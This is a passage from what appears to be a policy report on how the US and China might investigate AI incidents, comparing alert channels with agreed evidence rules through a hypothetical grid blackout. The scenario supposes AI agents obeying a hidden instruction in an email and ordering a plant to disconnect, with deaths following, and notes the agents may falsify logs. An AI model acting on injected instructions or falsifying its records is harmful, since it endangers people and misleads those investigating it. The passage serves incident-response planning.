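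A neutral investigator has better prospects, but each side would object to different candidates. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, though it was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Wu and Feng, 2026, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*). In November another spokesperson objected to closed, exclusive groups in AI when asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Beijing would see a panel drawn from American allies as another such group. Washington has shown little enthusiasm for a larger UN role, so a UN panel might fail because the United States objected.

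A third country could host the investigation even if the two governments chose the investigators. Singapore is an obvious candidate. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes contributions from researchers at Alibaba, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute. This shows that people from rival laboratories will work together there on research priorities, though examining an accusation against one of their employers would be much harder. A host could provide a secure reading room and keep sealed copies of evidence, so neither company would have to open its offices to investigators. Each government would still need to trust that the host's security service was not reading the files.

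Godek and Elmgren propose a more modest arrangement that may suit the two countries better. A standing dialogue modelled on the maritime talks would review incidents afterwards, with technical officials and company representatives in its subgroups. In the maritime talks, Chinese and American officers already review encounters between their ships and planes without inspecting each other's vessels. A similar review of AI incidents would come too late to calm a crisis and would depend on what information each side chose to share. It could still produce a shared account of an accident, which the two governments never reached for the 2001 collision.

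### The first 72 hours with only an alert channel

Suppose countries A and B have agreed on a channel like the one between the United States and China, with no duty to use it and no rules about evidence. Suppose also that A's power grid fails at six o'clock on a winter evening.

| Hours after the failure | What happens | Where it could break down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | B's company sees its agents sending odd commands and stops them | The company may not recognise its own agents, or may not have to tell its government |
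| 3 to 12 | B's government sends a short alert naming the model, and A warns its other utilities | The alert may reach a ministry in A that has no contact with the power companies |
| 12 to 24 | Power returns, and A learns that several people have died. It asks whether someone hijacked the agents, and B's contact promises to check | B has no duty to reply |
| 24 to 48 | A's engineers find old malware from B on the grid, and a minister speaks of sabotage | A may mistake unrelated spying for the cause |
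| 48 to 72 | B replies that its company is investigating. The company installs a corrected model | The old version may be gone, and A may already be preparing sanctions |

The alert would still be useful, because it could stop the same agents from disconnecting a second grid and A would know within hours which company to ask. But it would have little effect on A's suspicion of B. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a call from B lowered A's estimate of the probability that B was guilty only from 30% to 24%, and the malware would probably raise it again.

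Slow replies would cause much of the damage. If B took the full 48 hours that the American and Chinese defence link allows, the two governments could complete only one exchange of question and answer in the first three days. With a four-hour limit, they could complete as many as 18. Even a weak duty to reply, which B could meet by saying "we do not know yet", would give A something other than silence to interpret.

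### The same 72 hours with agreed rules on evidence

Now suppose that A and B had also agreed, a few years earlier, on how to handle the evidence. Under their agreement, companies must preserve their logs and the exact model version as soon as they suspect an incident. The governments exchange digital fingerprints of these files, answer a fixed list of questions, and let a neutral investigator they have both already approved read a few hours of records in a third country. Neither government may use what it learns to justify sanctions.

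| Hours after the failure | What happens | Where it could break down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | B's company stops the agents and preserves its logs and the model | If the company notices nothing, it preserves nothing until A asks |
| 3 to 12 | The alert includes the fingerprints, and A's utility preserves its own records | The agents may have falsified some of the logs |
| 12 to 24 | B answers the fixed questions. Both governments announce that they are in contact and do not know the cause | A leader may accuse the other side anyway |
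| 24 to 48 | Each side sends the agreed hours of records to the reading room | Either may withhold records as state secrets |
| 48 to 72 | The investigator compares the two sets and reports a sequence of events | The facts may implicate B, or show what happened without showing who was behind it |

The investigator could not explain the whole blackout by the third evening. A large panel took almost eleven months to explain the Iberian blackout. A useful early report might establish only that the agents read an email containing a hidden instruction at 5:41, ordered a plant to disconnect at 5:52, and received no unusual commands from B's company in between. A would still not know who wrote the email, but it would have a good reason to look for the sender before retaliating against B, and other utilities could start blocking similar messages.

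Unlike the first version, this one could make A more suspicious of an innocent B than if the two had never made an agreement. B might refuse access because the logs would reveal a separate intelligence operation. In the earlier example, a refusal raised A's estimate of the other state's guilt to about 49% if that state had promised access, compared with 26% if it had promised nothing. The rules should therefore let each side withhold a narrow class of records, as long as the investigator can confirm that the records fall outside the hours and systems in question.

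The other weak point is that a country could suspend the arrangement before an incident happens. If B had done so a month before the blackout, in a dispute over chips or a visit to a contested territory, A would get neither the alert nor the reading room. But if each country's own law required companies to preserve logs, B's company would still have to keep them, and an investigator could read them once the two governments were speaking again.
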